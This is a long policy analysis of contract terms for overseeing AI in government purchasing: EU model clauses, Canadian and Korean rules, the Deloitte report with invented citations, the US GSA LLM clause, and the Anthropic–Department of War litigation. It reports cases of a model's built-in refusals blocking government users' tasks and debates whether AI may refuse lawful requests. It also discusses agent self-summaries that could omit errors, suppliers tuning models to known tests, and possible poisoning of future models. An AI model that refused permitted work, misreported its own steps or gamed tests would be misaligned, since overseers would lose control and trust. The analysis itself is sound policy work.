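The best-known critic of the clauses is Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol. He argues that they leave the difficult decisions to empty annexes. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he returns repeatedly to the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which requires an "appropriate" level of each and refers to Annex G for the accuracy figures. Annex G contains only an instruction to describe the required levels of accuracy. The annexes on transparency and human oversight are similar, and the one on robustness and security is not much fuller. He thinks the 2025 revision changed almost nothing of substance and that the commentary doesn't help buyers apply the clauses.

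Sanchez-Graells argued in an earlier post on the 2023 version that a buyer becomes a "rule-taker" whichever of three ways it uses to fill an annex. If it refers to a technical standard, it adopts rules written by standards bodies, and he doesn't trust the way these bodies work to produce a high level of protection. If it negotiates with the supplier, the supplier knows far more about the technology. If it asks bidders to propose their own terms, they will choose terms they can comfortably meet.

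Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulatory tunnelling". A legislature sets a goal such as effective oversight, the contract repeats it, and standards bodies and private companies decide what it means. Any defects in the AI Act also end up in the contracts. Before the Act was final, he also worried that suppliers might be able to classify their own systems as not high-risk, and that buyers could then choose the light clauses to save themselves trouble.

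His strongest criticism is that only a few skilled and well-funded buyers could complete the annexes properly, and those buyers would probably have written similar terms without help. Everyone else, he argues, gets an official-looking document that may persuade them the problem is solved. He therefore considers the clauses marginally useful at best, and at worst a source of complacency. He objects less to the drafting than to regulation by contract. He would have an independent authority decide whether public bodies may buy particular AI systems, and certify the standards behind those purchases.

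Parts of the clauses that he doesn't discuss support his view. Under the high-risk version, the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment. "Delivery" happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. If Annex F is blank, the buyer has little to check any of this against.

If an agency complains that reviewers are approving a hundred refusals an hour, the supplier can point to an override button, a warning about automation bias and a working stop control, and may well have complied with Article 7. The agency could have prevented this by writing a planted-error test into Annex F.

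Sanchez-Graells's criticism fits the accuracy article better than the oversight article, which he grants contains some useful description of what oversight means at a minimum. A small town that leaves every annex blank still gets a right to a stop button, a way to override the system, automatic logs and a yearly audit. If the town would otherwise have signed the supplier's standard contract, that could be a real improvement.

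The European Commission's *Procurement of AI community of practice and EU AI Model Contractual Clauses* presents the clauses as standard terms that help public buyers align their contracts with the Act. When many buyers use the same wording, smaller suppliers can spread the cost of complying over more customers, and lawyers on both sides spend less time on definitions. Buyers can also copy each other's work. For example, an annex that Rotterdam wrote for a benefits system would fit a contract in Lyon with few changes.

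The annexes also have to be partly blank, because a sensible error rate for a chatbot that answers questions about parking would be reckless in a system that assesses child benefits. Buyers still need guidance, and Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of developed options for each annex. For Annex F, a buyer could already start from the *Human oversight guideline*, a guide to Article 14 published by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

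The disagreement thus depends largely on what buyers do with the annexes, and there is little public evidence about that. The Dutch government has at least adopted the approach. *AI-module hoog risico bij modelovereenkomst ARBIT2022* (2024), from PIANOo, the state's procurement advice centre, adds a high-risk AI module to the government's standard IT contract, with wording close to the 2023 draft.

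The evidence that private companies widely use the clauses is weaker. Oregon State Bar's guide calls the clauses "battle-tested" and says they are rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. But the law firms it quotes mostly say that companies may find the clauses useful, which doesn't show that anyone has signed them. *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, a note from another law firm, Cooley, likewise recommends them as a practical tool for private organisations. A few dozen signed contracts with their annexes would be much better evidence.

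### Canada and South Korea put duties on the buyer

The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments when they use software to make or support administrative decisions, whether they bought the software or built it. The directive doesn't cover national security systems, provinces or private companies.

Before a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. The level depends on how much the system's decisions could affect things such as people's rights, health or economic interests, and how easily the effects could be reversed. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Requirements for outside review and staff training also increase with the level.

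The directive is much more definite than the phrase "appropriate and proportionate", because an official can look up whether a person has to decide, and the supplier cannot negotiate a different answer. A department that buys proprietary software must also keep the right to access it, test it and let outside parties audit it. The department needs the supplier's agreement to do this, so it has to put these rights in the contract.

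The directive also has weaknesses. The department answers the questionnaire about its own project, so it has some reason to prefer answers that lead to a lower level. The directive's rule that a person makes the final decision doesn't specify how carefully that person must examine the case. The government enforces the directive mainly internally, although the department must publish its assessment, which journalists and researchers can check.

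Canada also keeps a list of AI suppliers that have qualified in advance to sell to federal departments. It began in 2019 with 73 companies, sorted into three bands by the size of contract they could win, up to C$9 million. Applicants had to show competence in AI ethics as well as technical ability. The list makes buying quicker and screens out some unsuitable firms. But companies qualify before anyone knows which system a department will buy, so a place on the list doesn't show whether people will be able to supervise that system. The directive's requirements still apply to the system itself.

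South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires state bodies that want to use "high-impact" AI to give priority consideration to products that have been assessed for their effects on fundamental rights (Article 35). High-impact AI means systems in areas such as health care, hiring and public services that can seriously affect people's lives or rights. A company that supplies such a system must try to carry out the assessment in advance.

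Public buyers must consider assessed products, but they may still buy unassessed ones. If two bids are otherwise similar, the assessed product should have the advantage. If the unassessed product is much cheaper, the buyer can probably still choose it after duly considering the assessed one. The preference doesn't depend on what the assessment found about human oversight, so a supplier may gain from a thorough assessment of a poorly supervised system. A separate article of the Act directly requires companies to ensure human management and supervision of high-impact AI, whoever their customers are.

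### The UK, Australia and the Deloitte refund

The UK's procurement notes on AI are mainly about disclosure. The Cabinet Office issued Procurement Policy Note 02/24 in March 2024 and replaced it with PPN 017 in February 2025, when new procurement law took effect. The notes, addressed to central government departments and their agencies, include sample questions for bidders. One is whether the bidder used AI to write its tender and, if so, whether it checked the text for accuracy. Another is whether it will use AI to deliver the service.

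The notes are government policy, but buyers can choose whether to ask the questions, and the answers are for information only and are not scored. A department that asks will know that the service uses AI, but it still has to decide who should supervise the AI and write that into the contract. The notes contain no clause comparable to Article 7.

The model clauses from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency are far more detailed and include a circuit breaker and an approval step for new models, but departments can choose whether to use them. A separate policy on the responsible use of AI is binding, and since September 2024 it has required most federal agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement on how they use AI. These duties apply to the agency, and to a supplier only if the agency puts corresponding terms into the contract.

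A supplier that uses AI in its own work can deliver errors to a public buyer, as happened in Australia in 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and software that automatically penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version in October disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model for part of the work. Deloitte repaid the final instalment, a little under A$98,000. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

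The model clauses for consultants would have required Deloitte to get approval before using AI. That would have alerted the department but wouldn't have corrected the footnotes. Correcting them required someone to look up the references, and neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department's did so before publication. For a written report, the most useful oversight term may be one that requires a named person at the supplier to confirm having opened every source, and the buyer to check a random sample before paying.

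The refund was also a weak deterrent. Deloitte repaid about 22 percent of the fee, and only after an outsider had found the errors. If a consultant expects to lose A$98,000 when caught and thinks the chance of being caught is one in two, the expected loss is A$49,000. If money were the only concern, the consultant would gain by skipping any checks that cost more than that. The worldwide bad publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did, but a little-known firm would have less reputation to lose.

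It is unclear whether the refund changed any federal contract rule. Disclosure became a more prominent issue for departments that hire consultants. But the model clauses that would require it are guidance, so each department decides whether to include them in its contracts.

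## What do government buyers in the United States require?

The White House budget office tells federal agencies how to supervise the AI they use, and agencies pass part of that work on to suppliers through contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government buy through, published two drafts of a standard AI clause in 2026. The final version took effect on October 19. States and cities have separate rules, under which they mostly ask suppliers for information.

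### Three memos from the budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the first two of its current AI memos in April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that recommends refusing a disability benefit would normally count.

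An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its effects before using it. While using it, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight suited to the use, and give affected people a way to appeal. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memo doesn't define "suited to the use", so two agencies could run the same software with very different amounts of oversight.

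M-25-22 covers purchasing. It binds agencies and affects suppliers only through the contracts that agencies write. If an agency buys a high-impact system, the contract must let the agency carry out its duties under M-25-21. For example, GSA's first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to provide, on request, any information the agency needed to complete the impact assessment under M-25-21.

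M-26-04, from December 2025, covers large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on very large amounts of data to produce text and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the memo's two "unbiased AI principles" as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that LLM contracts would include these principles, and the memo expires after two years. It calls for suppliers to provide documents about the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. Although this memo has the most specific LLM contract terms, it has little to do with human oversight because it doesn't require anyone to review what an LLM decides.

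### One clause in three versions

Many agencies order through GSA's contracts, so one clause can apply to agencies that would never have negotiated AI terms themselves. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the Federal Supply Schedule and several other government-wide contracts among those meant to include the clause. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies place a substantial share of the orders, according to the Business Software Alliance.

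GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, days before the deadline in M-26-04. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that suppliers quickly criticised the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government. GSA postponed the clause and published a much-changed draft on June 17. In the accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments until August 3.

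GSA then adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulation that it can use before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains in place until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. An October alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, says GSA planned to put the clause into its main schedule of contracts on November 6.

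| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | AI that a supplier provides or uses under a GSA contract | GSA contracts where an LLM processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases of products in which an LLM is a material feature; normally not a supplier's internal use |
| **Human oversight** | Means of oversight, intervention and traceability, with summaries of intermediate steps | Kept | Unconfirmed |
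| **Refusals by the AI** | No refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| **Flow-down** | Supplier answers for every AI provider it relies on | Separate terms for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| **Notice of weakened safeguards** | Within seven days of identifying the change | Seven days, with an exception for unplanned and emergency changes | Within seven days |
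| **Government testing** | Automated tests at any time, using undisclosed benchmarks | Same, but GSA must reveal benchmarks behind a penalty for bias | Right to automated tests kept |
| **Suspension** | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| **Liability for removing the system** | Reasonable costs after termination for breaching the unbiased AI principles | Same, after written notice, with a cap set for each contract | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

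### What happened to the oversight paragraph

The March draft required suppliers to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". When a system worked in several steps, as an AI agent does, it had to summarise the steps between the request and the answer. It also had to explain why it sent a request to one model rather than another, and show how it had retrieved information, with links to its sources and relevant excerpts from them.

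If a caseworker asked an agent whether a veteran qualified for a benefit and the agent recommended refusal, under this paragraph the caseworker could open the policy document the agent relied on and notice that it was two years out of date. The EU's model clauses are less specific about an agent's intermediate steps, but they require a stop button and a way to override an output, whereas the March draft didn't explain what "intervention" meant.

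The summary is the weak point because the system is describing its own work and may omit the step that went wrong. Links and excerpts are better evidence because the caseworker can compare them with the original document. The paragraph also covered only the tool. Whether a trained caseworker has time to open the links depends on how the agency meets its own duties under M-25-21.

Pullin and colleagues list human oversight among the core requirements that didn't change in the first revision, in June. The LLM still had to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output, and that record had to be auditable, including when the model worked as an agent.

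It's less clear whether the final text keeps the oversight paragraph. Will's account covers changes to the clause's scope, neutrality rules, flow-down, suspension and liability, but doesn't mention that paragraph. GSA wrote that it didn't expect to post a line-by-line comparison of the versions. The paragraph may well have survived, since the Business Software Alliance had asked GSA to narrow the requirement for intermediate steps, not to drop traceability. Readers would need to check the final clause's wording to know whether it gives agencies the March draft's rights over an agent's records.

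### How much of an agent's work should the log show?

The Business Software Alliance worried that the June draft could force suppliers to disclose a model's private reasoning, its internal mechanics and the logic that routes requests between models. It proposed that suppliers should only have to keep enough records for the government to investigate, govern, secure and troubleshoot its own use of the system.

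That is a sensible test, as long as the agency decides what an investigation needs. To find out why an agent refused a claim, an official would want the model version, the documents it retrieved, the other software it called and the recommendation it gave. None of this requires the supplier to publish how it built the model. But a supplier could abuse the narrower standard by deciding for itself that a final answer and a timestamp are enough. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft also protected trade secrets from its documentation duties, which gives a reluctant supplier another reason to withhold information.

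The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, raised another objection in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Many members use LLMs as everyday office tools, and the coalition argued that logging every use by every employee would be unworkable. This objection is reasonable for a consultant who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, but much weaker for a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. However, the clause's duties depend on whether an LLM handles government data, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do.

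Because the clause covers only LLMs, it excludes some of the government's riskiest software. A statistical model that flags benefit claims as fraudulent can be high-impact under M-25-21. The March draft covered such a model, but the June and final versions don't, so an agency that buys one has to write its own oversight terms under M-25-22. Yet the clause could apply to a chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday leave, and require all the same paperwork as for any other LLM.

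### A privacy rule that could keep reviewers out

The clause's data rules could hinder human oversight. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which meant the supplier's staff could view government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The June draft went further and called for automated processing "without human content review" during normal operations. It defined government data to include everything the LLM produced.

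The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out the contradiction, noting that a supplier's employees on a consulting contract have to read the LLM's output to do their job. The coalition couldn't tell whether the draft allowed people to review outputs for safety or accuracy, even when the government had asked them to.

If a supplier's staff check proposed refusals under a benefits contract, a literal reading would stop them from opening the files. GSA presumably had the reasonable aim of keeping a model developer's engineers from browsing government records. The June draft let a contracting officer authorise exceptions, but an official would have to spot the problem and put the exception in writing, and a cautious supplier might remove its reviewers in the meantime.

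The same draft called for the supplier's audit logs to track processing without capturing the data. Such a log might show that the system handled a file at 10:42 but not what was in it. The agency would have to keep the applicant's information and the recommendation in its own records so that an appeals officer could compare them.

Will reports that the final text gives more kinds of companies access to government data, including those that provide hosting, technical support, security and maintenance, but only as far as the contract requires. A supplier that employs reviewers should still ask for written permission to give them access, because checking an LLM's decisions may not count as technical support.

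### Should the AI be allowed to refuse?

The March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft didn't require the supplier to retrain the model, so refusals learned in training could remain. But the supplier would probably have had to remove any separate filter that enforced its usage policy.

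Suppose an agency asks a commercial LLM to sort thousands of people by the political opinions they have posted online, which the supplier's policy forbids. If the agency's lawyers considered the request lawful, the supplier could not have let its policy block the answer. The civil-liberties objection is that such policies protect people who have no part in the contract, and that the law often lags behind new surveillance tools, so a great deal may be lawful.

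There is a serious argument for banning suppliers from refusing government uses. Voters can replace a government but not a software company's policy team, and a supplier that changes its policy halfway through a contract could disrupt a public service. Agencies could address that risk by requiring suppliers to disclose their restrictions before the award and give notice of changes. A blanket ban on refusals goes much further than necessary, but the Pentagon made a similar demand of the AI company Anthropic.

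GSA dropped both provisions in June. Pullin and colleagues report that GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes defined in the contract and the product's commercially available features. This was probably GSA's most important concession for people outside the contract, although suppliers had commercial reasons for wanting it.

The June draft could still discourage some safeguards. It tightened the neutrality rule by requiring suppliers to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that a model's built-in content moderation might cause compliance problems under this rule, and advised suppliers to record government-relevant requests that their models declined. The Business Software Alliance saw a contradiction in requiring suppliers to reduce bias in outputs when filtering those outputs might breach the neutrality principle.

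The final text removes most of the neutrality language. Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", so a supplier may still worry about how its model handles political topics.

### Who can make the model developer comply?

Most companies that sell AI to the government rent access to an LLM from its developer and add their own software. The March draft made the supplier responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause, even if the developer had never signed anything. The June draft divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with a flow-down clause for each. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that those terms would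 still apply to companies outside the main contract.

Suppliers answered that they could not impose the terms on LLM developers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that large developers offer standard agreements and won't negotiate government terms with each customer or sign a separate statement of compliance for each contract. The Business Software Alliance called the requirement a "flow up", since a small supplier would have to dictate terms to a much larger company. The Alliance also cited a June letter in which three Republican senators complained that the clause made suppliers liable for AI companies that have no direct contract with the government.

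This was the industry's strongest objection, because a developer with a huge commercial market doesn't need any one government supplier. But the government itself is a large customer, so the coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading LLM developers and publish a list of accepted companies. GSA would have more leverage than a single supplier, and a small supplier could compete without having to persuade a large AI developer to change its contract.

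In the final version, GSA instead limited the clause's flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data and, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, do work such as developing, deploying or monitoring the LLM. Nvidia had asked for this approach over the summer, when its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

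How much this helps depends on where the model runs. If a supplier downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the government's data, and the supplier can keep its own logs. If the supplier sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer handles the data and the clause applies to the developer. The supplier then depends on the developer for records of what the model did, and may have little power to demand them.

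The main supplier must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. It can show compliance through contract terms that pass its obligations on to subcontractors, signed statements from them and records of its checks. The Business Software Alliance wanted existing security certifications and auditors' reports to count as well. Such documents can show that a company protects its data, but they show little about whether an AI agent's log is accurate or whether a caseworker can override the agent. An agency that cares about oversight should ask for a demonstration of both.

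### Tests, warnings and penalties

All three versions let the government run automated tests on a supplier's LLM. In the drafts, GSA could keep the test questions secret. The Business Software Alliance objected that suppliers couldn't design a product to meet standards they hadn't seen, and wanted advance notice and recognised public benchmarks.

GSA could reasonably publish its criteria and keep the test questions secret. A supplier that knows the questions can tune its model to them, just as reviewers would be more careful with files they knew contained planted errors. The tests don't measure whether the people who use the model catch its mistakes, so an agency that wants to test its reviewers needs a separate contract term or its own internal programme.

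A supplier has seven days to report a change that materially reduces the LLM's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, not when it takes effect, so the warning is useful but late. If a benefits office handles 500 cases each working day, and the supplier notices the change immediately but takes the full week to report it, about 2,500 cases pass through the altered system before the office hears about it. The number is far higher if the supplier takes a month to notice.

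The June draft also required 30 days' notice of planned material changes. The Business Software Alliance replied that cloud software changes constantly and that holding back a security patch for a month could be dangerous. It proposed a prompt report after an emergency patch. For planned changes that affect decisions, however, an agency needs advance notice to test the new model before using it on real people.

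The final text lets the government suspend use of the LLM "at any time". The drafts tied suspension to unresolved performance issues, so a supplier might have disputed whether one existed. An official who sees a worrying pattern can now act before proving its cause, provided the agency has enough staff to do the work by hand.

The financial penalty became weaker and more predictable. The March draft made suppliers pay the reasonable costs of removing a system if the government ended the contract because they had breached the unbiased AI principles. The June draft capped this liability but left contracting officers to fill in the percentage, so bidders couldn't price the risk. The final version caps it at 25 percent of the value of the affected order. If removing a system bought under a $4 million order cost $1.5 million, the supplier would owe at most $1 million and the agency would pay the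 other $500,000.

In both drafts, this penalty applied only to breaches of the truthfulness and neutrality rules. A supplier that failed to meet an oversight requirement, such as providing an audit trail, could still lose the contract, but it wouldn't have owed removal costs under this provision.

### What the final scope leaves out

GSA's largest concession was to narrow the clause's scope. The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature. It normally doesn't apply when a supplier uses an LLM internally and the government never receives or accesses the tool, though a contracting officer can decide otherwise.

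Suppliers had pressed for this change because the earlier drafts could have covered any consultant with an AI writing assistant. But the change also excludes work like Deloitte's in Australia, where the firm used AI to help write a government report that contained invented references. If an American agency commissioned a similar report, this clause would probably not require the supplier to disclose its use of AI. The agency would have to add its own requirement, as M-25-22 allows.

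The same gap affects services in which the supplier's own staff run the AI, such as the reviews that Medicare buys in the WISeR pilot. An agency can negotiate its own terms about those reviewers, but a standard clause is most valuable to agencies that wouldn't know what to ask for.

The industry's reaction was mixed even after GSA conceded so much. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the neutrality principles. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's protection of suppliers' intellectual property but asked for a phased introduction. GSA made the final clause effective three weeks after posting it. In October, *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that earlier commenters were relieved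 by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

Federal acquisition rules also do not govern how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). An agency could therefore use software to score a bidder's promises of human oversight, and no purchasing rule would require a person to check the score.

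### States and cities

New York came closest to making human review a condition of purchase. The LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using or buying automated systems for benefits and other important decisions without ongoing human review. The reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions.

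The legislature amended the law in early 2025 and largely replaced these duties with disclosure requirements. Agencies must list the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office keeps an inventory of AI systems. A supplier that relies on a summary of the original law could badly overestimate what New York requires. An agency can still copy the original definition of human review into a contract, where it would be a better starting point than the word "meaningful" alone.

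California's purchasing rules came from a 2023 executive order and apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they offer and complete a fact sheet about it, and the agency must assess the risk before buying. This makes it harder for a supplier to include AI in an ordinary software contract without the agency knowing. The agency's assessment and the terms it then negotiates mainly determine how closely people must supervise the system.

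A separate California law requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. In 2025, state agencies reported that they had none, although the state's prisons used software to score people's risk of reoffending. Even a strict rule for high-risk systems won't add human reviewers if an agency can classify its system as low-risk.

The city of San José launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and the coalition's questionnaires and contract templates remain voluntary. Their main advantage for a small city is that other cities ask for the same information. A supplier that would ignore one town's own form has more reason to complete a fact sheet it can send to dozens of customers.

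## What happens when the buyer wants fewer limits on AI than the supplier?

Most of the public buyers described so far wanted suppliers to add controls to their AI. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, used its buying power to press the AI company Anthropic to drop two. Anthropic did not allow Claude, its family of large language models, to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The Department then excluded the company as a national security risk, and two federal courts reached opposite results about the measures against it.

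### From a contract term to a ban

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned the two disputed uses.

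In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. (GSA proposed a similar licence for its own contracts in March and dropped it in June.)

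Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men allowed the military up to six months to switch to other products.

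Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different law. The Department of War's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. The California court dates that order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6. Either way, the 180 days would end at the start of September.

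Negotiations continued. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk memo on March 2, emailed Amodei on March 4 that the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued in a California court and in the D.C. Circuit on March 9. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case on August 27. A month later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Department of War's exclusion of Claude (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

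| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law behind the designation** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain security act |
| **Actions under review** | The § 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | The § 4713 exclusion of Claude |
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
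| **Free speech** | Unlawful retaliation | Lawful response to a refused contract term |
| **Notice to Anthropic** | Required beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| **Result** | Anthropic won most of its claims | The exclusion stands |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, not open disputes over contract terms. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and that the Department tests each new model first. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might poison a future model.

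Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that. Anthropic differed from them in its public criticism, and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that the government had punished the company for protected speech.

The Department had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth never told Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. The Department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Department free to choose another AI supplier.

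The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader definition. Under § 4713, a supply-chain risk includes the chance that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic openly builds into Claude had stopped it from performing government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

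Some of that evidence looks weaker given the California record. One episode of refused prompts in that record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. But the majority was right to worry that a model that has learned to refuse certain requests can fail in the field without anyone at Anthropic intervening, and testing may not reveal every such request.

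Both judgments can stand because they concern different actions. Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to hear challenges to § 4713 exclusions, so Lin could not rule on the § 4713 exclusion. The D.C. Circuit did not review the § 3252 designation, Trump's order or Hegseth's order to contractors. The different definitions also explain much of the disagreement about what counts as a risk.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations at the same time and relied largely on the same memo. Timing may explain part of the courts' disagreement about notice. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that by early June Anthropic had received the Department's decision on reconsidering the exclusion. But one court found retaliation for speech, while the other found an ordinary contract dispute.

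In practice, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and so can defence contractors when they work for other customers. The Justice Department had already conceded much of this when defending the § 3252 designation. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could keep using Claude for other federal or commercial work. Hegseth's original announcement had made no such exception.

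### The dissent and the next appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. According to Clearinghouse, she disagreed over the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. Its summary seems to be missing a "not", because she evidently thought that Anthropic fell outside the definition. The judges had already divided this way at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

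On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

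The full D.C. Circuit had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) reviewed its record in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with the California ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one. In August, the government's appeal against Lin's preliminary order of March was on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's decision.

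### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Department's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict the armed forces by law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a software company's management. In a sworn statement, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. During an attack, an officer would have little time to wait for a company to interpret its usage policy. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the President and the Secretary must balance the competing risks.

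This argument is stronger because AI models are opaque. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. A buyer in that position has to trust the supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

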